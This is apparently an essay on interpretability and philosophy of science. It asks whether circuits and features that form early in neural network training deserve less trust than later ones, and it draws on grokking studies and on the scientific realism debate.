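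By the end of training, the model did this in three steps. Some attention heads detected that "John" had appeared twice. Others used this information to steer attention away from the repeated name. A third group, called name-mover heads, then copied the remaining name to the output, while other heads lowered the score of the repeated one.

In the 160-million-weight model, the heads that did these jobs changed. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. In a separate number-sequence continuation task, the main head lost its role near the end of training, just as a different head took over. Performance stayed about the same throughout.

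To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers switched off the heads expected to carry out each step and compared the damage with that from switching off every head that could affect the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage. For the name movers and the heads that lowered the repeated name's score, the share was more than 70 percent. These shares stayed fairly stable after the circuit had formed, so the algorithm seems to have stayed the same while the heads carrying it out changed.

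So counting the surviving attention heads would greatly exaggerate how much a model's algorithm changes. But Tigges and colleagues defined their measures from the finished algorithm and applied them only once all its parts had appeared, so they would have missed a different algorithm used earlier in training. They also tested the algorithm's stability on only this task, which they chose partly because small models can do it, and they expect that harder tasks could allow more than one algorithm.

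### Suppressing an early structure

Watching a model train can't show what it would have learned if an early structure had never formed. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words. In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly begin to link grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests." Soon afterward, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

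The researchers added a term to the loss that depended on how much attention the model paid to these grammatical neighbors:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention to grammatical neighbors

A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps, averaged over three random starts, the models scored as follows:

| Attention to grammatical neighbors | Loss on missing words | Score on general language tasks | Accuracy on grammar |
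|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the models worse at grammar, so it isn't just a by-product. Encouraging it throughout didn't improve their grammar and made them worse at everything else. A model that must constantly attend to grammatical links has less attention left for other useful relationships.

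Without the structure, the models learned something else, and their loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, well before the grammatical structure would usually have formed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models were using the words in a passage with little regard to how close they were to the missing word. If the researchers ended the suppression before the models learned this alternative, the grammatical structure still formed, even sooner than usual. It never rose as sharply as usual if they waited too long. The models did worst when the suppression ended while they were learning the alternative.

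Unlike in grokking, where a better solution displaces an early one, the early solution here seems to have blocked a better one, so its survival doesn't show that it was good. Chen's team also argue that the grammatical structure can crowd out useful alternatives if it forms too soon, because briefly suppressing it improved the loss. The evidence for this is weaker. The improvement was only 0.02 and was no longer significant after longer training, and the researchers had chosen to suppress the structure for 3,000 steps because that setting gave the lowest test loss at the same point in training.

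### Looking for grokking in pretraining

If language models go through something like grokking, they should memorize some of their training text well before they can use what it contains. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for this delay at ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, another language model with public checkpoints. It measures memorization by the loss on training passages, and generalization by performance on standard tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Each area has 10,000 training passages and 10,000 test examples. The paper uses these tests instead of the usual test loss because a correct program, for instance, can differ from the reference answer.

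A model that knows English and arithmetic can predict much of a passage it has never seen, so a low loss on a training passage doesn't show that the model memorized it. A fairer measure of memorization would compare the loss on training passages with the loss on similar passages left out of training. If the loss were 2.0 on the training passages and 2.1 on the others, memorization could explain at most the difference of 0.1.

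The two measures also test different skills. In modular arithmetic, the training and test sums are the same kind of problem, so a gap in accuracy between them suggests memorization. But continuing a passage about algebra is easier than solving an algebra problem, so a model could get better at continuing passages long before it gets better at solving problems, without ever replacing a memorizing circuit.

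Ten evenly spaced checkpoints would miss a change as early and brief as the one in Pythia's first thousand or so steps. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* also concentrates on examples that the model consistently answers correctly before training ends. This makes it easier to tell when the model began to answer them correctly, but it excludes examples that the model got right and later got wrong, which are the most relevant to studying turnover.

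### A language with a known grammar

Researchers who invent a language know its rules, so they can check what a model learns against them. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, generated sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence started as one hidden symbol and went through three rounds of splitting, in which every symbol became two or three others. This produced 8 to 27 visible symbols, and a transformer had to predict the last one. Even with only three-way splits, the grammar allowed about 10 million billion sentences, far too many to memorize.

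Neighboring symbols in this language can be misleading, because three symbols may come from a single three-way split even though the first two also form a legal pair. In Parley's grammar, that happened by chance about a quarter of the time. The best possible method, the inside-outside algorithm, first works upward from the visible symbols and records every hidden symbol that could have produced each stretch. It then works back down and uses the rest of the sentence to rule out the ones that don't fit.

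The transformer's loss fell in stages, and the plateaus matched values Parley had calculated for predictors that use only part of the hidden structure. At first the network relied on the last few symbols and used only its early layers, in line with the general tendency to learn simple statistics first. Later, its middle layers encoded the most abstract hidden symbols, and the layers after them refined the prediction.

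The early concept correctly captured which short sequences are common, but it didn't distinguish real grammatical units from accidental ones. The better algorithm still starts from short sequences, so the network may have incorporated its early knowledge into this algorithm instead of discarding it. Parley tracked the hidden symbols by reading them from the activations, which doesn't show whether the network uses them. Removing the information about short sequences from the early layers of the finished network would test whether its later predictions still depend on that information.

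## The argument from past turnover in the history of science

Scientists have no answer key for their theories, just as researchers have none for language models. Philosophers have long argued about how much a theory's success proves, given that so many successful theories were later replaced. Some of their arguments apply to networks almost unchanged, while others depend on facts about science that have no counterpart in training.

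### Success without truth

Kyle Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) opens with the scientific realist claim that we have good reason to believe our best current theories are true, or at least probably or approximately true. Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) attacked a detailed version of this view, which held that newer theories in a mature science are closer to the truth than older ones, that their central terms name things that exist, and that new theories preserve what their predecessors got right. Realists argued that these claims must be true because they explain why science works.

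Laudan's main counterexamples were the ethers, the subtle fluids that physicists and chemists of the 18th and 19th centuries used to explain heat, electricity and light. Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in an ether implied that the shadow of a disc should have a bright spot at its center, a startling prediction that proved correct. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, but physicists no longer believe in it. Laudan listed a dozen such cases, including phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, and the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids.

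He also gave examples of the reverse, theories that were right about what exists but were unsuccessful. Atomic theory explained so little in the 18th century that most chemists dropped it. Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents failed for some thirty years, until geologists accepted a heavily modified version. Similarly, in the network that grokked addition modulo 113, the correct algorithm was forming for thousands of epochs while loss on unseen sums stayed high, so a researcher who judged by test results alone would have dismissed the algorithm.

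Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, points out that Laudan never presented his argument as an induction. Laudan's list of successful but false theories proves only that a theory can succeed without being true. Predicting that today's theories will also fail requires a further step, which Stanford summarized in 2006: past theories had the same impressive virtues as present ones and turned out to be false, so we should expect the same of ours.

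Stanford worries more about what he calls unconceived alternatives. Scientists can choose only among the theories they have thought of. If earlier scientists repeatedly overlooked theories that would have been better supported, present scientists are probably overlooking some too. He means ordinary scientific theories, not the artificial rivals that philosophers construct to match every prediction of an existing theory.

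Training can miss better solutions in a similar way, because each update depends on how the loss changes close to the current weights, which doesn't show whether there is a better solution far away. When Gibson and colleagues trained networks on the same Markov chains, some found the general method early, while others still lacked it much later. Unlike historians, though, researchers can start again from different random weights and see which alternatives turn up.

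### The same argument about training

Applied to circuits instead of theories, the pessimistic induction goes like this:

1. Early in training, some circuits get nearly all the training examples right.
2. Further training displaces many of these circuits.
3. A circuit that training displaces usually didn't track real structure.
4. So success on the training data is weak evidence that a circuit tracks real structure.
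5. The evidence for a late circuit is also mainly its success on the training data.
6. So the evidence that late circuits track real structure is weak too.

The third premise is easy to overlook because the theories that science replaces are usually false. Physicists dropped the ether because they concluded that it didn't exist. Training drops circuits for other reasons, such as the size of the weights they need. Ungrokking removed a correct rule for addition, and the memorized sums that grokking removes were all correct too. The premise therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of network, and it is false for some kinds.

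The fifth premise also fails in the best-studied cases. Researchers can test a late circuit on examples not used in training, and for modular arithmetic they can also compare it with the mathematics. The premise is more accurate for a language model's features, which researchers mostly identify by reading passages of text.

Realists object that if our theories were false, their success would be a miracle. Norton quotes Bas van Fraassen's Darwinian reply that successful theories are no more surprising than well-adapted animals, because scientists have discarded the unsuccessful ones. This describes training fairly well, since training strengthens whatever lowers the loss. But selection explains only the kind of success it selects for. Training on half of the division table selects for right answers on that half, which doesn't explain why the network also gets the other half right. Norton sees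 a related gap in van Fraassen's reply, since capturing something deeper than surface regularities may make a theory more likely to survive.

### Why early concepts in particular

The induction's conclusion applies to circuits of every age, so it gives no reason to trust late concepts more than early ones, and it weakens any reasons people may have had for doing so. Someone who distrusts only early concepts holds a different view, that training brings a network closer to the truth, which is a version of the realist claim Laudan was attacking. A critic who cites displaced circuits as a warning about early concepts, but relies on the circuits that replaced them, has to explain what the late circuits have that the early ones lacked.

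Freeborn (2026) argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that training usually first finds a patchwork of disconnected components that each work locally. Once predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to combine these components into a single structure that applies broadly. Networks can still unify their solutions, typically when something strongly favors simpler ones. Weight decay seems to do this in modular addition, so there is good reason to trust late circuits more than early ones in that case.

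But if a patchwork is the default, many networks will finish training with one too. A network can also apply one simple rule throughout and still be wrong, as when it names every digit by its color.

"Late" is also ambiguous. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, the memorizing circuit was the latest one at epoch 1,000, and a researcher who saw the near-perfect training accuracy might well have stopped there. Laudan makes a similar complaint about realists who say they defend only "mature" sciences. If a science counts as mature only once its new theories preserve the old ones, then mature theories survive by definition. Calling a circuit mature because nothing has displaced it so far would be equally empty. Prakash and Martin's digit network looked finished at a million steps, but it lost much of its accuracy over the next nine million.

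### Counting the failures

Much of the turnover in a history can come from a few unstable positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network does ten jobs. For nine of them, a circuit forms once and stays. For the tenth, the network goes through 21 circuits and discards 20. Two-thirds of the 30 circuits are discarded, yet at any checkpoint, at least nine of the ten circuits in use will survive. The philosopher Marc Lange calls it the turnover fallacy to infer from a high rate of past replacement that most of what is now in place will be replaced.

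A pessimist can avoid the fallacy by choosing a checkpoint first and then measuring what share of the circuits active at that point later disappeared. Among the features that Ge and colleagues tracked in Pythia, most of those that formed during training lasted, which supports the optimist. The addition network had only one task, and another circuit later replaced the one that performed it at epoch 1,000. Lange's point therefore matters a good deal for language models, where one attention head that keeps changing its function can add several entries to the list of failures, but it hardly matters for grokking.

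Selection also distorts the count. Laudan chose theories because they had failed. Norton describes how Moti Mizrahi tried to correct for this by drawing 40 theories and 40 laws at random from an inventory of past science. Scientists had abandoned six of the theories (15 percent) and five of the laws (12.5 percent). With a sample this small, the true share of abandoned theories in the inventory could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 29 percent, but even 29 percent is well short of a majority. It is harder to say whether the inventory is representative, since forgotten theories are the most likely to be missing from it.

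Studies of circuits have the same selection bias as Laudan's list. Modular arithmetic became a favorite subject because networks trained on it can generalize long after they fit the training data. A network that learns a good solution at once and keeps it gives researchers less to write about. A fairer estimate of how often circuits are replaced would start with features drawn at random from an early checkpoint, before anyone knew whether they would last.

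Even a fair count of failures can be misleading, as Peter Lewis argued in 2001. To use invented numbers again, suppose that only 50 of 1,000 candidate circuits track real structure, and that 90 percent of these succeed on the training data, compared with 10 percent of the other 950. That makes 45 real successes and 95 false ones, so 68 percent of the successful circuits don't track real structure, as the pessimist says. But success has raised the probability that a circuit is real from 5 percent to 32 percent. If half of the candidates had been real, 90 percent of the circuits that passed the same test would have been real. The record of failures may therefore show only that real structure was rare among the candidates, even though success was a good guide to it.

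Pessimists reply that nobody knows how rare true theories are among current candidates. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender raised this objection to both sides in 2004, since the no-miracles argument depends on the same unknown rate. Researchers may be able to measure the corresponding rate for a network trained on an artificial task, because they know the structure they built into the task and can count the features that match it. For a language model, they don't have a list of candidate features.

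### More evidence, or the same evidence again

Another reply, which Ludwig Fahrbach developed in 2011, is that past failures give little reason to doubt present theories, because these rest on far more evidence. But physicists in 1890 also had more evidence than anyone before them, and they believed in the ether. So the reply works only if the recent growth in evidence was exceptional and our best theories stayed stable during it.

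Whether late circuits also rest on more evidence depends on how the network gets its data. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied trained on about 3,830 sums. It had processed about 5.4 million examples by epoch 1,400, when memorization ended, and about 54 million by epoch 14,000, but these were the same 3,830 sums repeated. The training data therefore supported the final algorithm no more at the end than at the start.

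The extra passes gave the network more time but no new evidence. More time may help the network find a better solution, so it helps with Stanford's problem, the better alternative that nobody has come up with yet. Fahrbach's argument, however, needs new evidence. Repeated passes can also do harm, because networks that train for long enough on partly false labels memorize the false ones.

Language models usually receive mostly new text throughout training. The Pythia checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compared range from 1 billion tokens of training to 286 billion. Late features in such a model rest on much more evidence than early ones, so Fahrbach's reply has some force here.

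A late feature has less of an evidential advantage when all the data shares a defect, because the advantage holds only over rivals that the additional data could have exposed. In the invented mushroom collection, more specimens numbered by the same collector would support the odd-number rule as strongly as any rule about poison. One mushroom from a different collection could distinguish between the two.

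### What survives a change of theory

The best-known attempt to save something from the wreckage is John Worrall's structural realism, which Norton discusses at length. Worrall accepted that science often gets the nature of things wrong but argued that it tends to keep the structure. His example was an equation that Fresnel derived by treating light as a wave in an elastic ether. For light polarized in one particular direction, it gives the strength of the reflected wave, R, compared with that of the incoming one, I:

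R / I = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

Here i is the angle at which light arrives and r the angle at which it continues into the new material. If light strikes glass at 45 degrees, it continues at about 28 degrees, and the ratio is 0.09. At about 56 degrees, the two angles add up to 90, the tangent in the denominator becomes infinite, and nothing reflects. Maxwell's theory later described light as a disturbance in an electromagnetic field, which is nothing like an elastic solid, but it contains the same equation.

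Worrall admitted that this was unusually neat. More often, the old equations survive only as an approximation to the new ones. Before relativity, physicists converted positions between two observers moving at relative speed v with x′ = x − vt. Relativity multiplies the right-hand side by a factor that, at the speed of the Earth around the Sun, exceeds 1 by only about 5 parts in a billion, so the old equation still works for most purposes. But the old theory also implied that all observers agree about which events happen at the same time, which is false in relativity. Norton objects that taking the limit of low speeds erases what was new about relativity.

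The regression networks are an example of this second kind. As the number of training tasks grows, the known-tasks estimator approaches ridge regression, so the general method is a limiting case of the memorizing one. With only a few tasks, though, the two can give very different answers, and a network that replaces the general method with the memorizing one keeps little that is useful for a new task.

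To apply Worrall's idea to circuits, one first has to say what structure is. Earlier results suggest several possibilities, and they give different verdicts:

| What might count as retained structure | Case | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| The component that does a job | Attention heads that copy a name in Pythia | No, other heads took over |
| The sequence of steps | The same task in Pythia | Apparently yes |
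| The direction that encodes a feature | Pythia features before and after about step 1,000 | Mostly no |
| A shared part of two circuits | First attention layer in the Markov-chain networks | Yes |
| A partial truth about the subject | The sign of a rearrangement | Yes, in a minor role |
| Right answers on the training examples | Modular addition | Yes |

The last row shows how easily the defense becomes trivial. If keeping the right answers is enough, every replacement that leaves training accuracy intact retains structure. A stricter standard would require some part of the old computation to survive in the new one. The sign of a rearrangement meets that standard, but the memorized sums, as far as anyone can tell, contributed nothing to the rotation algorithm.

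Philosophers have the same trouble. Norton notes that they have identified structure with formulas and with constructions from set theory, graph theory and other branches of mathematics. He also thinks that people can reliably identify the lasting part of a theory only afterward. He and Jon Bain traced theories of the electron from J. J. Thomson's experiments in 1897 to modern particle physics. They found that the electron's Hamiltonian, a mathematical expression for its energy, stayed remarkably stable, though Thomson had no way of knowing that it would.

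Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, considers a method for identifying in advance at least some of the parts of a theory that contribute to its success and some that are idle. Researchers can try something like this directly on a network by ablating parts of an early circuit while it is in use to see which ones matter. But training can still replace the parts that matter. One of the Pythia heads that copied names later stopped doing so. In the addition example, the network relied entirely on the memorized sums when training began to displace them.

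Parts of a network may also be the wrong thing to count. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes the worry that some parts, such as individual weight values, may have no meaning. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that such models do represent their subjects, but as highly idealized models, and largely as wholes. If he is right, counting the surviving circuits could miss what a network has retained, because a changed set of parts may make up much the same model. Intervening on whole computations would then be more informative than listing the weights or heads that survive.

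### Norton's objections to the whole induction

Norton rejects the pessimistic induction altogether. One of his reasons, taken from Elay Shech, is that an induction needs background facts that make its cases alike. A chemist can infer a substance's melting point from one pure sample because pure samples of the same substance behave alike. The history of science has no such uniformity. Ancient astronomers and modern geneticists used different methods and different kinds of explanation, so we can't predict failures in one field from failures in the other.

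Training runs are much more uniform. In a typical grokking experiment, the network's design, the data and the rule for updating the weights stay fixed throughout, and when Nanda and colleagues repeated their run from four other random starts, memorization came first every time. That is good evidence that memorization would also come first in a sixth run, but someone who predicts that a language model will lose its early features because a small transformer lost its memorized sums is in the position Shech describes.

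Norton's most serious objection to the induction, which he credits to Stathis Psillos, is that it leaves out present evidence. Astronomers have no reason to doubt that the planets circle the Sun just because Ptolemy had them circle the Earth. The evidence for the present view is specific and strong, and old mistakes are at most a reason to check it carefully. Similarly strong evidence supports the account of the addition network, which kept its accuracy when researchers replaced the outputs of its neurons with trigonometric formulas. Statistics about displaced circuits should count for little against that result. Most features of language models lack comparable evidence, so the record of past turnover deserves more weight there.

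He adds that the argument is self-defeating because it uses induction to cast doubt on induction. If we can't trust inductive reasoning in our best science, we can hardly trust it in a loose generalization about history. This objection doesn't apply to networks, because a researcher who makes the argument about a network's circuits isn't questioning their own reasoning.

Norton argues instead that evidence can make a scientific claim very probable but never certain, and that we have to judge each claim's probability separately. He draws an analogy with a 20-year-old American, who will live another 20,319 days on average. If this person infers every day that they will live to see the next, they will on average be right 20,318 times and wrong once, and we wouldn't call the inference worthless because of that one error.

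### Concepts without objects and features with the wrong ones

Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, compares how scientists revise concepts with how networks acquire new features, looking for methods that each side could borrow from the other. He doesn't apply the pessimistic induction to training, and neither do Laudan and Norton, so the numbered version above is an adaptation.

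Votsis writes that some concepts are empty and others only seem to be. Ptolemy's astronomy relied on an empty one, the equant, a point in space that corresponds to nothing real. Caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, only seems empty. It doesn't exist, but its supporters correctly held that adding heat raises the pressure inside a body and makes it expand. They thought this happened because particles of caloric pushed one another apart, while the modern explanation is that the body's own particles hit its boundaries harder. Both explanations include the same relation between heat and expansion.

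Still other concepts have the wrong boundaries. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets and left out the Earth. Votsis says that concepts are especially likely to have such errors when they are new, which is as close as he comes to the suspicion of early concepts. He recommends redrawing the boundary. Pythia's early detector for "ans" has the wrong boundary when it serves as a sign of the plural, and a later feature for plural nouns has a better one.

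Votsis doubts that a model's features can be empty. A feature is by definition measurable, so it always measures something, though perhaps not what people intended. He mainly discusses the variables that go into a model and the new variables that programs derive from them. The point seems to extend to features inside a network, since their activations are also calculated from the input. For example, a feature for odd catalogue numbers does detect odd numbers.

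If this is right, the ether has no exact counterpart in a network. The pessimist's examples would all have to be features that respond to the wrong thing, or to too much or too little of the right one. Those are real faults, but more can be salvaged from such features than from a theory about a substance that doesn't exist. But responding to something is a low standard, since even a random network's features meet it.

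### Real features and artifacts

A useful feature can also be neither a real property of the subject nor mere noise. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls such a feature an artifact. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, but it is produced by the way the camera handles bright light, not by a glowing disc in the scene. On one of Buckner's cycling routes in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no other auras during his time there, so the aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

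His subject is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a famous case, a change too slight for people to see led a network to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Researchers first assumed that the networks were reacting to quirks of their training data. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later found that networks trained only on such altered images also did well on ordinary ones. The networks were evidently using patterns that people can't see but that do help with prediction.

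Buckner warns against concluding either that these patterns are real properties of pandas or that they are illusions. Our inability to see a pattern proves little about whether it is real. Many birds have an additional type of color-detecting cell, so plumage that looks dull to us may look full of contrasts to them. He proposes three ways to tell artifacts from real features: tracing which choices in a network's design produce the feature, checking whether quite different methods also find it, and testing whether changing the feature in the world changes anything else.

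The addition networks show how the first two could work. Waves appear in run after run, but their frequencies depend on the random starting weights.

Shortcuts are harder to catch by comparing networks of different designs. Shah and colleagues found that four standard image networks all relied on the digit in the top half of a picture and ignored the vehicle below. Agreement among methods is good evidence only when the methods don't share a source of error, and these networks shared their training data. Comparing networks trained on different data would be a better check.

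Testing by intervention does rule out the catalogue numbers, because renumbering a mushroom doesn't make it safe to eat. But it would also rule out white gills, which are a real warning sign. Painting them brown wouldn't make the mushroom safe, because white gills indicate a poisonous species without causing the poison. Buckner himself thinks that requiring a feature to have effects of its own may be too strict for some sciences. He also stresses that whether something is an artifact depends on what people want to know. For example, J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares, and for his audience they were part of the scene.

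### Age as evidence

None of these tests uses a feature's age. Age might still be helpful when a researcher knows nothing else about a feature, and Bayes' rule shows what it would take:

P(real | early) = P(early | real) × P(real) / [P(early | real) × P(real) + P(early | unreal) × P(unreal)]

Here "real" means that the feature tracks real structure. In words, the probability that an early feature is real depends on how common real features are, how many of them appear early, and how many of the unreal ones do. Suppose that there are two training settings with 1,000 features each and that half of the features in each are real. In setting A, 30 percent of the real features and 80 percent of the unreal ones appear early. In setting B, the figures are 90 and 10 percent. All these numbers are invented:

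| | Setting A | Setting B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and real | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Early and unreal | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Probability that an early feature is real | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Probability that a late feature is real | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

An early appearance is a strong reason for distrust in setting A and an equally strong reason for trust in setting B. Networks that learn a shortcut before the real pattern resemble setting A, while networks that learn true labels before false ones resemble setting B.

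A researcher who pools the two settings gets 0.57, barely above the 0.50 that applied before the feature's age was considered. That figure matches neither setting, and it depends on how many features come from each. If three-quarters came from setting A, it would drop to 0.42, and early appearance would become a mild reason for distrust.

How much trust early features deserve also depends on the share of all features that are real. If 90 percent of the features in setting A were real, an early one would be real with probability 0.77 and a late one with probability 0.97. Early features would then deserve less trust than late ones, but still quite a lot.

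Nobody has measured these percentages for a language model trained on ordinary text. Researchers could estimate them in artificial languages like Parley's, whose grammar is known. They would record when each feature first appears, check it against the rules that produced the sentences, and repeat the count with different amounts of data and different training settings.
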